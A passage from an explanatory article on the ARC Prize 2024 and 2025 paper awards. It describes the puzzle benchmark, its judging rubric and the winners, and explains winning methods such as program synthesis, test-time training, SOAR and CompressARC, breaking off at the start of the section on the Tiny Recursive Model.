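# The ARC Prize paper awards of 2024 and 2025: the winning papers and what they show about general reasoning

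## The contest, the puzzles and how the papers were judged

ARC Prize is a yearly contest for AI systems that solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. The AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched it in June 2024. A non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, now runs it on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The puzzles belong to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which Chollet published in 2019 as a first attempt to measure artificial general intelligence. He defines this as a system that efficiently learns new skills and solves problems its makers did not prepare it for. Each puzzle therefore follows its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should help little with a new one.

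Most of the prize money depends on scores. The largest award, the Grand Prize, goes to open-source entries that solve at least 85% of a hidden set of puzzles, and no team won it in 2024 or 2025. The organisers also award prizes for papers that explain new ways of solving the puzzles, and a paper can win even if the system it describes solves few of them.

### A worked puzzle

A puzzle gives the solver a few demonstration pairs, each consisting of an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The median puzzle has three pairs, according to *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers' technical report on that year's contest (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs read as the digits 0 to 9. The solver must infer the rule from the pairs and then produce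 the whole output grid for a new test input, with two attempts per test input.

Here is an invented puzzle on very small grids, with 0 for an empty cell:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test

3 0 0     0 0 0        0 7 0     0 0 0        4 0 6     ? ? ?
0 0 5  →  0 0 0        0 0 0  →  0 7 0        0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     3 0 5        2 8 0     2 8 0        0 1 9     ? ? ?
```

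Coloured cells fall down their columns and stack up. The correct answer has an empty top row, then 0 0 6, then 4 1 9.

An inductive solver looks for a program that turns both demonstration inputs into their outputs, then runs it on the test input. Suppose its first candidate moves every coloured cell to the bottom row. That works for the first pair but fails on the second, where 7 and 8 would land in the same cell, so the solver drops the candidate and keeps looking. Researchers call this program synthesis, whether a search algorithm assembles the programs or a language model writes them.

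In transduction, a neural network takes in the demonstration pairs and the test input and predicts the nine output values directly, without writing a program. The solver then has no rule to check against the pairs, but the puzzle's rule doesn't have to be easy to write as code.

Test-time training updates a network's weights on the demonstration pairs of one puzzle before the network answers it. The network has usually already been trained on a large general body of data, which is called pretraining. Two pairs are very little to learn from, so researchers add altered copies, a practice known as augmentation. They might replace every 3 with a 9, or reflect all the grids left to right, and the cells still fall. A quarter turn also keeps the puzzle consistent if it applies to every grid, though the cells then slide sideways.

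The real puzzles require much more than this. In one example from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. Another includes a key made of small rectangles with holes, which show what colour to give any shape with the same number of holes.

### Hidden puzzles and human scores

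The organisers keep three evaluation sets, which differ in who has had access to them. Anyone can download the public set. The semi-private set is unpublished, but the organisers have sent its puzzles to commercial models, so some of it may have leaked. The private set decides the prizes. The organisers have neither published it nor sent it to commercial models, though human testers have worked through its puzzles.

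The organisers keep the hidden puzzles from leaking by having entrants upload their code, which Kaggle runs without an internet connection. This rules out entries that call a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. In 2025 each entry had twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors to answer 240 puzzles, half of them semi-private and half private. During the contest the leaderboard showed only the semi-private score. Teams learned their private score after the contest closed and they published their code.

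Human scores on these puzzles depend a lot on how they are measured. On the private set of the 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, the organisers tested two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Crowd workers did much worse in *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,729 people online and gave most of them five puzzles each from the public training and evaluation sets. On the evaluation set, the average success rate was 60.2% within two attempts, the number the contest allows, and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants on that set left before finishing, so the three-attempt figure could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. Still, 98.8% of the evaluation puzzles were solved by at least one person.

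For ARC-AGI-2, the harder set that the contest has used since 2025, the organisers tested 407 members of the public in supervised sessions and paid them a fee plus $5 per solved puzzle. Chollet and colleagues report that each puzzle in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, because the organisers removed those that fewer than two had solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 rests on this selection. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and they solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted. A system that scores 85% therefore does better than the typical participant and falls short only of the combined successes of several people.

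### Why the organisers replaced ARC-AGI-1

The private set of ARC-AGI-1 had only 100 puzzles, and every contest since the first in 2020 had reused them. By the end of 2024, entrants had received roughly 10,000 scores on these puzzles. Each score revealed a little about the hidden puzzles, so over thousands of entries teams could tune their systems to the set without seeing it.

Many of the puzzles could also be solved with plain computing power. The best entry of 2020 solved only 20% of the private set, but that year's entries together solved 49%. They used variants of brute-force program search, which tries enormous numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fits. ARC Prize (2024) conceded when it announced that year's winners that a large fraction of the puzzles were therefore of little use for measuring general intelligence. It added that the three evaluation sets probably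 differed in difficulty, so scores on different sets are hard to compare. Shortly after the 2024 contest, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on the semi-private set, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but different puzzles, which combine several rules, apply a rule in steps that each depend on the last, or make the rule depend on a cue in the grid. The organisers also matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. The ARChitects' winning entry from the 2024 contest scored 56.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. The public version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% and 3.0% on the same sets. Chollet and colleagues advise against treating ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as meaningful, because a system can get them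 from lucky pattern matches.

### The rubric

Judges for the 2025 paper awards give each paper a mark from 0 to 5 in six equally weighted categories, and the papers with the most points win (ARC Prize, 2025). Every paper must belong to a Kaggle entry, whose score counts towards the accuracy mark. The table lists the categories, with invented marks for two imaginary papers. Paper A describes a strong entry built from known techniques, and Paper B describes a weak entry built on a new idea.

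| Category | What the judges assess | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The entry's score on the leaderboard | 5 | 1 |
| Universality | How well the method carries over to problems outside the contest | 2 | 4 |
| Progress | How much the paper raises the chance that anyone reaches 85% | 4 | 3 |
| Theory | How well the paper explains why the method works, beyond how | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | How thoroughly the paper covers the entry | 4 | 4 |
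| Novelty | How new the method is compared with public research | 2 | 5 |
| Total (of 30) | | 19 | 22 |

Paper A scores four points higher than Paper B on accuracy but three points lower overall. Accuracy counts for at most a sixth of the total, and Paper B makes up the gap on theory and novelty alone. A high leaderboard score can also help under progress, because a strong open-source entry gives other teams a better starting point. The leaderboard plays no direct part in the other four categories.

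Nobody outside the organisation can repeat this calculation for the real papers, because under the rules the organisers will not share the evaluations, and the rules give no formula for turning a leaderboard score into a mark out of 5. The choice of formula affects how much accuracy separates the entries. For example, assume that marks are proportional to scores, and that the year's best entry solves 24% of the puzzles while another solves 8%. If a score of 100% is marked 5, the two entries get 1.2 and 0.4, a gap of 0.8. If the year's best score is marked 5, they get 5 and about 1.7, a gap of about 3.3. Ties go to the paper submitted first, and the organisers have final discretion over all prizes.

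Less is known about how the 2024 papers were judged. When ARC Prize announced the winners, it listed the papers and their prize money but gave no criteria.

### The winners

In both years, the top three papers won $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000, and five runners-up won $2,500 each, for a total of $87,500 a year.

| Award | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First, $50,000 | Li and colleagues, *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* | Jolicoeur-Martineau, *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* |
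| Second, $20,000 | Akyürek and colleagues, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* | Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* |
| Third, $5,000 | Bonnet and Macfarlane, *Searching Latent Program Spaces* | Liao and Gu, *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* |
| Runner-up, $2,500 | Franzen and colleagues, *The LLM ARChitect* | Joffe and Eliasmith, *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* |
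| Runner-up, $2,500 | Barbadillo, *Omni-ARC* | Berman, *From Parrots to Von Neumanns* |
| Runner-up, $2,500 | Fletcher-Hill, *Mini-ARC* | Pang, *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis* |
| Runner-up, $2,500 | Ouellette, *Towards Efficient Neurally-Guided Program Induction for ARC-AGI* | Guichard and colleagues, *ARC-NCA* |
| Runner-up, $2,500 | Puget, *A 2D nGPT Model For ARC Prize* | Ho and colleagues, *ArcMemo* |

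Lists of the 2025 winners differ slightly. In their technical report, Chollet and colleagues mention five runners-up in the text but name only four in the table, leaving out *ArcMemo*. The contest's winners page and the results announcement (ARC Prize, 2025) both include it.

The real awards resemble the imaginary case of Papers A and B. The top-scoring entry of 2025, from a team called NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The team won $25,000 for the score, but its paper received only an honourable mention, which carried no listed prize. The first-place paper reported about 8% on ARC-AGI-2. For the second-place paper, ARC Prize's winners page cites only a result on the older ARC-AGI-1. The page lists about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 for the third-place paper, which is below the organisers' threshold for a meaningful score. Similarly, in 2024 the ARChitects had the best eligible score,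 53.5%, but their paper, *The LLM ARChitect*, finished among the runners-up. A paper award is weak evidence that a system solves many puzzles. It means the judges thought well of the idea and its explanation. Because the marks are secret, the evidence for each idea has to come from the paper's experiments and from later work by others.

The organisers received 47 papers in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results of 4 December 2026, gives 708 for the third contest. The organisers kept the six categories for that contest and raised the prize money for papers to $450,000, according to ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* page. The first three places still share $75,000, and the other $375,000 is a pool for papers that score above 4.5 on the rubric. ARC Prize adds that the linked entry need not score high. But if 4.5 means the average of the six marks, a paper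 with a 2 for accuracy can't qualify for the pool, because even with five perfect marks it would average only 4.5.

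## Controlled comparisons: writing programs and training on each puzzle

Three of the six main winners adapt a pretrained language model to the puzzles and measure how much each part of their method contributes. They do this through ablations, experiments that compare versions of a system that differ in one respect. If only one part is removed and the score drops, that part caused the difference. Unless noted otherwise, the scores in this section are for the 400 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

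### Writing a program or predicting the answer

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024), Li, Hu and colleagues asked whether induction or transduction works better. They trained one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, separately for each approach on the same puzzles. Comparing two existing systems would not have answered the question, because such systems usually differ in their model and training data as well.

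This took far more puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 provides, so they generated their own. They first wrote 100 seed programs in Python by hand, each for one of the public training puzzles. Each program contains an English description of the solution, a function that turns an input grid into the output grid, and another that generates new input grids. The second function is needed because random grids rarely suit a puzzle's rule. For example, a puzzle about repairing a repeating pattern needs inputs with a damaged pattern.

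A language model then combined ideas from the seeds' descriptions into new descriptions and wrote code for each, using the most similar seeds as examples. Running the code produced the grids. The researchers threw out puzzles whose rule gave different outputs on repeated runs, whose grids were too large, or whose outputs copied the inputs. The main comparison used 100,000 synthetic puzzles.

Each synthetic puzzle comes with a correct output grid and a program that produces it. The transduction model learns to predict the grid, and the induction model learns to write the program:

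```
transduction loss = average of −log t(y | D, x)
induction loss    = average of −log i(f | D, x)
```

D stands for the demonstration pairs, x for the test input, y for the correct output grid and f for the program. The first formula uses t, the probability the transduction model assigns to the correct grid, and the second uses i, the probability the induction model assigns to the program. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities. A target with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 to the loss, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.7.

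For each puzzle, the induction model writes 2,048 programs, and the system keeps any that reproduce every demonstration output. The transduction model always gives an answer but has no comparable way to check it. Li and colleagues combine the two by giving priority to induction. If at least one program passes, the system runs a passing program on the test input and submits the result. Otherwise it submits the transduction model's prediction.

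Induction solved 18.78% of the puzzles, transduction 15.25%, and the combination 26.50%. The combination gained 7.7 points over induction alone, so induction had missed about half of the puzzles that transduction solved.

Some puzzles suit induction better, and others suit transduction. Even two identical networks solve slightly different puzzles if training starts from different random numbers, so Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind from different random starting points to check whether the difference was luck. Induction models tended to solve the same puzzles as other induction models, and transduction models the same as other transduction models, but there was no such correlation between the two kinds. On ConceptARC, a separate collection of similar puzzles sorted by concept, induction did better at counting, while transduction did better at judgements such as whether a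 shape is more horizontal or more vertical.

The overall ranking of the two approaches is less stable. The results above used puzzle descriptions written by GPT-4. When the researchers used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini instead, induction fell to 11.07% and transduction only to 13.50%, which put transduction ahead.

About 9% of the programs that fit every demonstration pair were still wrong. A majority vote would remove roughly half of these errors, because they were on puzzles where most of the fitting programs gave the right answer.

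For their largest system, the researchers wrote 60 more seeds, aimed at training puzzles their models had struggled with, and assembled 400,000 puzzles from several sources. Induction reached 38% with 20,000 programs per puzzle and a majority vote. Transduction scored 29.1% on its own, 35.3% when the system re-ranked candidate answers across altered copies of the puzzle, 39.3% with test-time training, and 43% with both, which is less than the sum of their separate gains would give. Induction and transduction combined solved 56.75%, close to the crowd workers' average of 60.2%.

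The larger system is a less clean comparison of the two approaches, because only the transduction model had test-time training and 100,000 of the added examples were for transduction alone. Induction also depends heavily on how much searching the system can do. In a version built for Kaggle that used less compute and tried only a few hundred programs per puzzle, induction solved 14%.

### Training on one puzzle at a time

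In Li and colleagues' system, test-time training was one addition among several. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, the later version of their award-winning paper, took the procedure apart to see which steps matter. For a puzzle with three demonstration pairs, A, B and C, it works as follows:

1. The system makes practice puzzles by leaving out one pair at a time. A and B become the demonstrations and C the test, then A and C the demonstrations and B the test, and so on. Changing the order of the demonstrations gives more variants.
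2. It adds rotated, reflected and recoloured copies, up to a limit of 250 practice puzzles.
3. It trains the model briefly on these. The model's original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Each puzzle gets its own adapter.
4. The adapted model answers several transformed versions of the real puzzle, and the system reverses the transformations. It then takes a vote in two rounds. The first picks the three most common answers within each type of transformation, and the second picks the two most common overall.

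The practice puzzles have the same form as the real one, so the model practises inferring a rule from examples. A simpler alternative would be to train it on each input-output pair separately. The researchers tested this and several other variants on 80 evaluation puzzles, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had already fine-tuned on synthetic puzzles.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
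|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No extra training on demonstration outputs inside the practice puzzles | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Separate pairs instead of practice puzzles | 18 |
| No rotated, reflected or recoloured copies in training | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The paper reports an overall improvement from 5% to 29%, but its other figures make sense only if 5 and 29 are numbers of puzzles. For example, it equates a drop of 11 puzzles with 38%, which is 11 out of 29. The table therefore treats 5 and 29 as numbers of puzzles.

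Augmentation makes the largest difference, followed by the practice-puzzle format. The three-puzzle gap at the top of the table could be due to chance. Akyürek and colleagues also chose settings such as the learning rate on these 80 puzzles, which may favour the full method.

On all 400 puzzles, the full procedure, which includes voting as well as training, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 18.3% to 47.1%. The researchers then applied the procedure to Li and colleagues' transduction model, which scored 53%, compared with 39.3% under its developers' simpler test-time training. Adding Li and colleagues' program-writing model raised the score to 61.9%, according to the paper's text, although its results table gives 62.8%.

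These experiments also qualify the finding that induction and transduction solve different puzzles. With its original training, Li and colleagues' transduction model solved only 42.2% of the puzzles that their program-writing model solved, but with the new procedure it solved 73.5%. Some of the difference therefore came from weak adaptation of the transduction model to each puzzle. The programs still added almost nine points to the better-trained model's score, so some difference remained.

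*The LLM ARChitect*, a 2024 runner-up by Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann, also relied on augmentation and used a single model both to propose answers and to judge them. In a follow-up paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), they added the parts of their system one at a time. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.3% at first and 44.5% with test-time training. It reached 62.5% when it also answered 16 altered copies of each puzzle and kept the two answers it had given the highest probability. Multiplying an answer's probabilities across altered copies, so that one very low value counts heavily against it, raised the score to 67.6%. A more systematic search for candidate answers raised it to 71.6%.

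### Training on failed programs

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not improve by solving puzzles and that much of its knowledge comes from programs people wrote. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tried to remove this dependence on human-written programs in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. Their system, SOAR, fine-tunes a language model on programs that language models wrote during earlier searches.

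Each round starts with an evolutionary search, in which the better programs become the starting point for new variants. The model writes 3,000 Python programs for a puzzle, and the system runs them on the demonstration inputs. The model then makes 3,000 attempts at repair. For each attempt, the prompt contains an earlier program, the outputs it produced and the correct demonstration outputs. The system mostly picks programs that already get some demonstrations right, but sometimes picks less promising ones. It then chooses the test output by a vote across all 6,000 programs, giving more weight to those that fit the demonstrations better.

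The search produces many failures, and SOAR uses them as training data by changing the puzzle to match the program. Take the falling-cells puzzle from the previous section, and suppose that the failed program, which moves every cell to the bottom row, keeps the lower one when two cells collide. In the second demonstration it loses the 7:

```
Input       Correct output   Program's output

0 7 0       0 0 0            0 0 0
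0 0 0       0 7 0            0 0 0
2 8 0       2 8 0            2 8 0
```

The program fails this puzzle, but it solves a different one, in which only the lowest cell of each column remains. SOAR replaces the correct outputs with the program's outputs and adds the new puzzle to the training data, with the program as its solution. The researchers call this hindsight relabelling. They also train the model on successful repairs, so it gets better at correcting programs as well as writing them.

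The benefit of training on failed attempts looks modest. On the 400 public training puzzles, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 29.3% by writing 3,000 programs per puzzle. Fine-tuning it only on correct programs raised this to 34.7%. Fine-tuning on a relabelled mix of the best and worst attempts gave 36.5%, a further gain of about seven puzzles. Fine-tuning on relabelled attempts picked at random did worse than using correct programs alone. Training the model to repair programs had a larger effect. With the same untrained model writing the first programs, it raised the score after the full search from 34.8% to 42.9%.

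The correct answers to these puzzles had helped to select the training data, so some of the gain may come from puzzles for which the search had already found the right program but voting had selected a wrong one. The evaluation puzzles are a better test. The table compares search alone with three stages of training, each with 6,000 programs per puzzle in the final search.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Search alone | Trained on own attempts | Trained on all models' attempts | After two more rounds on the evaluation puzzles |
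|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7) | 14.25% | 19.9% | 33.0% | 36.25% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14) | 19.87% | 24.5% | 39.1% | 42.75% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32) | 25.25% | 28.0% | 41.1% | 44.38% |
| Qwen2.5 (72) | 25.62% | 34.6% | 39.8% | 44.88% |
| Mistral Large 2 (123) | 26.25% | 28.5% | 40.1% | 45.50% |

For four of the five models, the largest gain comes from adding the other models' attempts, so "self-improving" describes the group better than it describes any single model. Because the pooled data also covers more rounds of search, the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having several models. The last two rounds use the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles but not the correct test outputs. They are a form of test-time training for a program-writing model and add 3 to 5.5 points.

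The final searches in the table are the same size, but SOAR has already used a great deal of computing on earlier ones. Pourcel and colleagues made a stricter comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model on the training puzzles. One round of SOAR needs 6,000 attempts before fine-tuning and 6,000 after it, and they estimate that fine-tuning adds about 5% to the computing, so they gave the model 12,600 attempts without fine-tuning. SOAR still did far better. A separate test on the evaluation puzzles suggests why, since the score without fine-tuning levelled off after about 5,200 attempts. This is good evidence that one round of learning helps more than using the same amount of computing for extra search. The comparison did not test the full system, which uses several rounds and five models.

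The paper's headline figure of 52% is the share of puzzles solved by a vote over 30,000 programs per puzzle, drawn from all five models. The best single model reached 45.5%. ARC Prize's technical report describes SOAR as improving performance "by up to 52%", which makes the solve rate sound like a gain. The gain over search alone was between 19 and 23 percentage points for each model.

SOAR needs no hand-written programs, but it does need the training puzzles with their answers and a model that can already write code. Some programs it found fit the demonstrations without expressing a general rule. They stored complete output grids and chose between them by input size. The researchers say such programs can distort the vote but are easy to filter out, because the answer appears in the code.

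Two of the 2025 runners-up also used evolutionary search. Jeremy Berman's system improves solutions written in ordinary language instead of Python, according to ARC Prize. Eric Pang's system works in Python and builds a library of reusable program parts to guide the search.

### Evidence from other tasks

An ablation can show that part of a method raises the score on a set of puzzles, but the reason may be specific to those puzzles. Augmentation, for example, relies on symmetries that most problems don't have. An ablation also doesn't show whether the public puzzles were in the original language model's pretraining data, a possibility that Akyürek and colleagues raise about Llama. Every version in the comparison would share that advantage, which is one reason to look at scores on hidden puzzles as well.

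The winning papers offer little evidence from outside ARC. Pourcel and colleagues tested SOAR only on ARC-AGI-1 and left software engineering and mathematics to future work. Li and colleagues also tested their method on ConceptARC, but it uses the same kind of grids. They expect the method to work best where a short program can describe the rule, as in extracting data from web pages, but they did not test this.

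In their follow-up paper, Franzen and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 128,000 Sudoku puzzles. Without test-time training, it solved 53% of 1,000 new ones. Whenever the correct solution was among the candidates, the scoring method picked it. This suggests that the scoring method works beyond ARC, at least on another grid puzzle with useful symmetries. The result provides little evidence about whether a model trained on ARC can solve unfamiliar problems, because this one was trained on so many Sudoku puzzles.

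Test-time training has the best evidence of the three winning methods. Akyürek and colleagues applied it to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly language-based tasks such as matching brackets, ordering adjectives and recommending films. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples per task. The model answered 50.5% of the questions correctly with the examples only in its prompt, and 57.8% after test-time training on practice problems made from the same examples. Training on each example separately raised the score from 50.5% to only 51.5%, so turning the examples into practice problems helped here too, even without rotated or recoloured copies.

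The gain on BIG-Bench Hard was much smaller than on ARC. Sharing one adapter across all tasks lowered accuracy on ARC but raised it on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instructions make the tasks easy to tell apart and practice on one can help with another. Accuracy rose by at least two points on 12 of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with some of the largest gains on bracket matching and other tasks with a regular structure. It fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on evaluating Boolean expressions, which requires step-by-step calculation.

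## Demonstrations and theory: small networks without large-scale pretraining

The systems in the previous section start from language models with billions of parameters. The other three main winners don't use such a model, and two of them solve at most a fifth of the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

These papers mainly offer existence proofs, which are working examples that refute a claim that something can't be done. If a network trained on a single puzzle can solve it, then solving such puzzles doesn't always require pretraining on the internet. A few clear cases are enough to establish this, but not to explain why the network succeeds or to show whether more computing would improve its results much or whether the method works on other problems. Each paper addresses those questions with an argument and some experiments, of varying strength.

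### Searching a continuous space of programs

Program search is hard partly because programs change abruptly. One wrong character can break a Python program altogether, and the failure gives little indication of what to change. In *Searching Latent Program Spaces* (2024), Macfarlane and Bonnet replace the written program with a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a 256-dimensional space. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the output, so the system can improve a bad program gradually. Their latent program network solves a puzzle in three stages:

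1. An encoder network turns each demonstration pair into a point, and the system averages the points.
2. A decoder network takes a point and an input grid and assigns probabilities to the possible output grids. The system tests the average point on the demonstration pairs and moves it in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct outputs. It repeats this many times.
3. The decoder applies the best point found to the test input.

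Each move in the second stage follows this formula:

```
z ← z + α × gradient of [log p(y1 | x1, z) + ... + log p(yn | xn, z)]
```

Here z is the point, α sets the size of the move, x1 to xn and y1 to yn are the demonstration inputs and outputs, and p is the decoder's probability. In the falling-cells puzzle, the first point might lead the decoder to put every coloured cell in the bottom row. The 7 in the second demonstration would then have a low probability in its correct place, and the search would move the point to raise that probability. Unlike in test-time training, the network's weights stay fixed and only the 256 numbers change.

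During training, the encoder never receives the pair whose output the decoder must predict. Otherwise it could encode that output in the point without learning anything about the rule.

Macfarlane and Bonnet designed a simpler task to study the search by itself. Each input is a black grid with one blue cell, and the output has a small pattern, different for each puzzle, at that position. A network with 1 million parameters solved 3.2% of these puzzles without the search and 67.5% after 100 moves. When training also included one move per example, it solved 8.6% without the search and 99.5% after 100 moves. Sampling 250 points from the encoder and keeping the best reached 10.2%, so the benefit comes from following the gradient, not just from trying more candidates.

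The search also helped with unfamiliar patterns. After training on patterns with half their cells coloured, the network solved 88% of fully coloured patterns with the search and none without it. Test-time training of a comparable network never got above 1.8%. On number sequences, which have no spatial layout, ten moves raised accuracy from 71% to 86%, but it fell to 82% after 100 moves.

The results on ARC-AGI-1 are weaker. For this benchmark, the researchers trained a network with 178 million parameters on 51 million input-output pairs from re-ARC, a collection of programs that generate new examples of the public training puzzles. In the paper's 2025 revision, the network solves 31 of the 400 evaluation puzzles (7.75%) without the search and 62 (15.5%) with it. Nearly all of the gain came early, and the last hundredfold increase in computing added one puzzle. Test-time training did about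 as well at high compute, with a best score of 16%. The two methods solved partly different puzzles, and together they solved 22%.

The network scored 78.5% on the original training puzzles, after training on generated examples that followed the same rules. The search can only find programs that the decoder can execute, and the decoder was trained on a few hundred rules. Macfarlane and Bonnet also blame the narrow range of training programs, but they did not test whether a wider range would fix the problem.

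### Compressing a puzzle to find its rule

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, also dropped the training examples. Their system, CompressARC, creates a small network with random weights for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone.

It is based on minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of some data is the one that encodes the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the explanation itself. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) had already applied this principle to ARC, using descriptive models of grids instead of a neural network.

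The falling-cells puzzle, for example, has five known grids: two demonstration inputs, two demonstration outputs and the test input. In *MADIL* (2025), another system that uses the principle, writing out a grid takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per cell, plus a few bits for the grid's size. Ignoring the sizes, the 45 known cells take 149.5 bits, of which the 27 input cells take 89.7. Given a correct rule, the output cells take almost no bits, because they follow from the inputs.

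A network produces probabilities for the colours of each cell, and correcting a cell to its true colour takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of that colour. If a confident network gives one colour a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine, a cell takes about 0.001 bits when that colour is correct and 13.1 bits when it is wrong. The table compares four ways of encoding the known grids. The latent code is the information the network receives as input.

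| What the network does | Bits for the latent code | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all ten colours equal probability | 0 | 149.5 | 149.5 |
| Copies all five grids from the code | 149.5 | 0.1 | 149.6 |
| Copies the inputs and moves coloured cells to the bottom row | 89.7 | 13.2 | 102.9 |
| Copies the inputs and lets coloured cells fall and stack | 89.7 | 0.1 | 89.8 |

The wrong rule loses the 7 in the second demonstration, and restoring it takes 13.1 bits. The correct rule gives the shortest total and also fills in the unknown test output. Copying all five grids would be just as accurate on the known cells but would not predict the missing ones.

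Liao and Gu, in *arc agi without pretraining*, a blog post on the same work, turn this kind of count into something a network can minimise. The full description has three parts, of which CompressARC's loss keeps two:

```
full length = bits for weights + bits for latent code + bits for corrections
loss        = KL(N(μ, σ²) || N(0, 1)) + cross-entropy on the known grids
```

The latent code starts as random noise from a standard normal distribution. Training gives each number in the code its own mean and standard deviation. The KL divergence measures how far the resulting distribution is from standard noise, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the value. A number that remains standard noise needs no bits. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 needs 3.3 bits, about as many as a coloured cell does. The cross-entropy measures the total number of bits needed for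 the corrections. Both terms change smoothly with the network's settings, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce them without a search through separate programs.

The loss excludes the unknown output, but the network generates it along with the known grids. After 2,000 training steps, the system submits the two answers it generated most often, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

The loss leaves the network's weights out of the full length, which creates a gap in the theory. CompressARC has 76,000 weights, which at 16 bits each would take 1.2 million bits. Even seven grids of the largest size, enough for three demonstration pairs and a test input, take only about 21,000 bits to write out. Including the weights would therefore make the "compressed" puzzle far longer than the original, and nothing in the loss penalizes the network for storing grids in its weights. Liao and Gu acknowledge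 that leaving the weights out is "somewhat reckless". They also found it helpful to count corrections more heavily than the latent code, another departure from a plain bit count. The compression principle motivates the method but can't by itself explain why the method works.

Inspecting trained networks gives more direct support. In one puzzle, each box's colour depends on its position relative to the centre. By the end of training, only 4 of the 18 arrays in the latent code still carried information. Among other things, they stored the positions of the dividing lines and a table matching colours to directions, much as a person might write down the rule. In some repeat runs, one of these four arrays lost its information, and the network then usually failed to find the correct answer.

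CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an RTX 4070, a consumer graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. ARC Prize gives its score as 20–34%, but the upper figure (34.75%) is for the public training set, which is easier and which Liao and Gu used to improve the network's design. ARC Prize also lists a score of 4% on ARC-AGI-2, but this figure does not appear in the paper.

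For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on the demonstration pairs of each puzzle. It solved 0.75%. Most of the difference must come from CompressARC's design, which contains a good deal of knowledge about these puzzles:

- Reordering the pairs, swapping colours, or rotating or reflecting the grids changes the network's output in the same way. Other systems have to learn these symmetries from altered copies.
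- Special layers shift information by one cell or carry it across the grid in eight directions.
- Black counts as background, and the system rules out colours that appear nowhere in the puzzle.
- Simple checks predict the size of the output, for example whether each output has the same size as its input.

Liao and Gu believe that particular layers are responsible for particular abilities. CompressARC can crop grids, fill gaps and join dots with lines, but it can't count, rotate or copy shapes, or repeat an operation many times. A brute-force rule search, which the paper includes in its comparison, had already solved ARC puzzles without training data, scoring 40% on the private set. The new result is that a neural network can solve puzzles without training data by gradient descent, if its designers build in the right assumptions.

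### Improving an answer in a loop

The first-place paper of 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, reports a much higher score, 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, with a network of 7 million parameters. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) repeatedly passes its answer through the same network. TRM simplifies an earlier system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*.

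The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters split between a fast network and a slow one. The fast network updates its internal state several times for each update of the slow one. Wang and colleagues compare this to the brain, with the slow network handling abstract planning and the fast one detailed computation. The training procedure, known as deep supervision, repeatedly compares the current answer with the correct one, adjusts the weights, and continues from the current internal states. A separate mechanism learns when to stop and move on to the next example.

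Training a network that runs in a loop normally requires a lot of memory, because the computer has to trace each error back through every pass. HRM traces it only through the last update of each network. This shortcut is mathematically justified if the internal states have reached a fixed point, where updates no longer change them. Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM is unlikely to reach one in so few updates, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM violates the fixed-point assumption.

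TRM drops the two networks, the biological analogy and the fixed-point assumption. It keeps a question x, a current answer y and a latent state z, which holds intermediate work:

```
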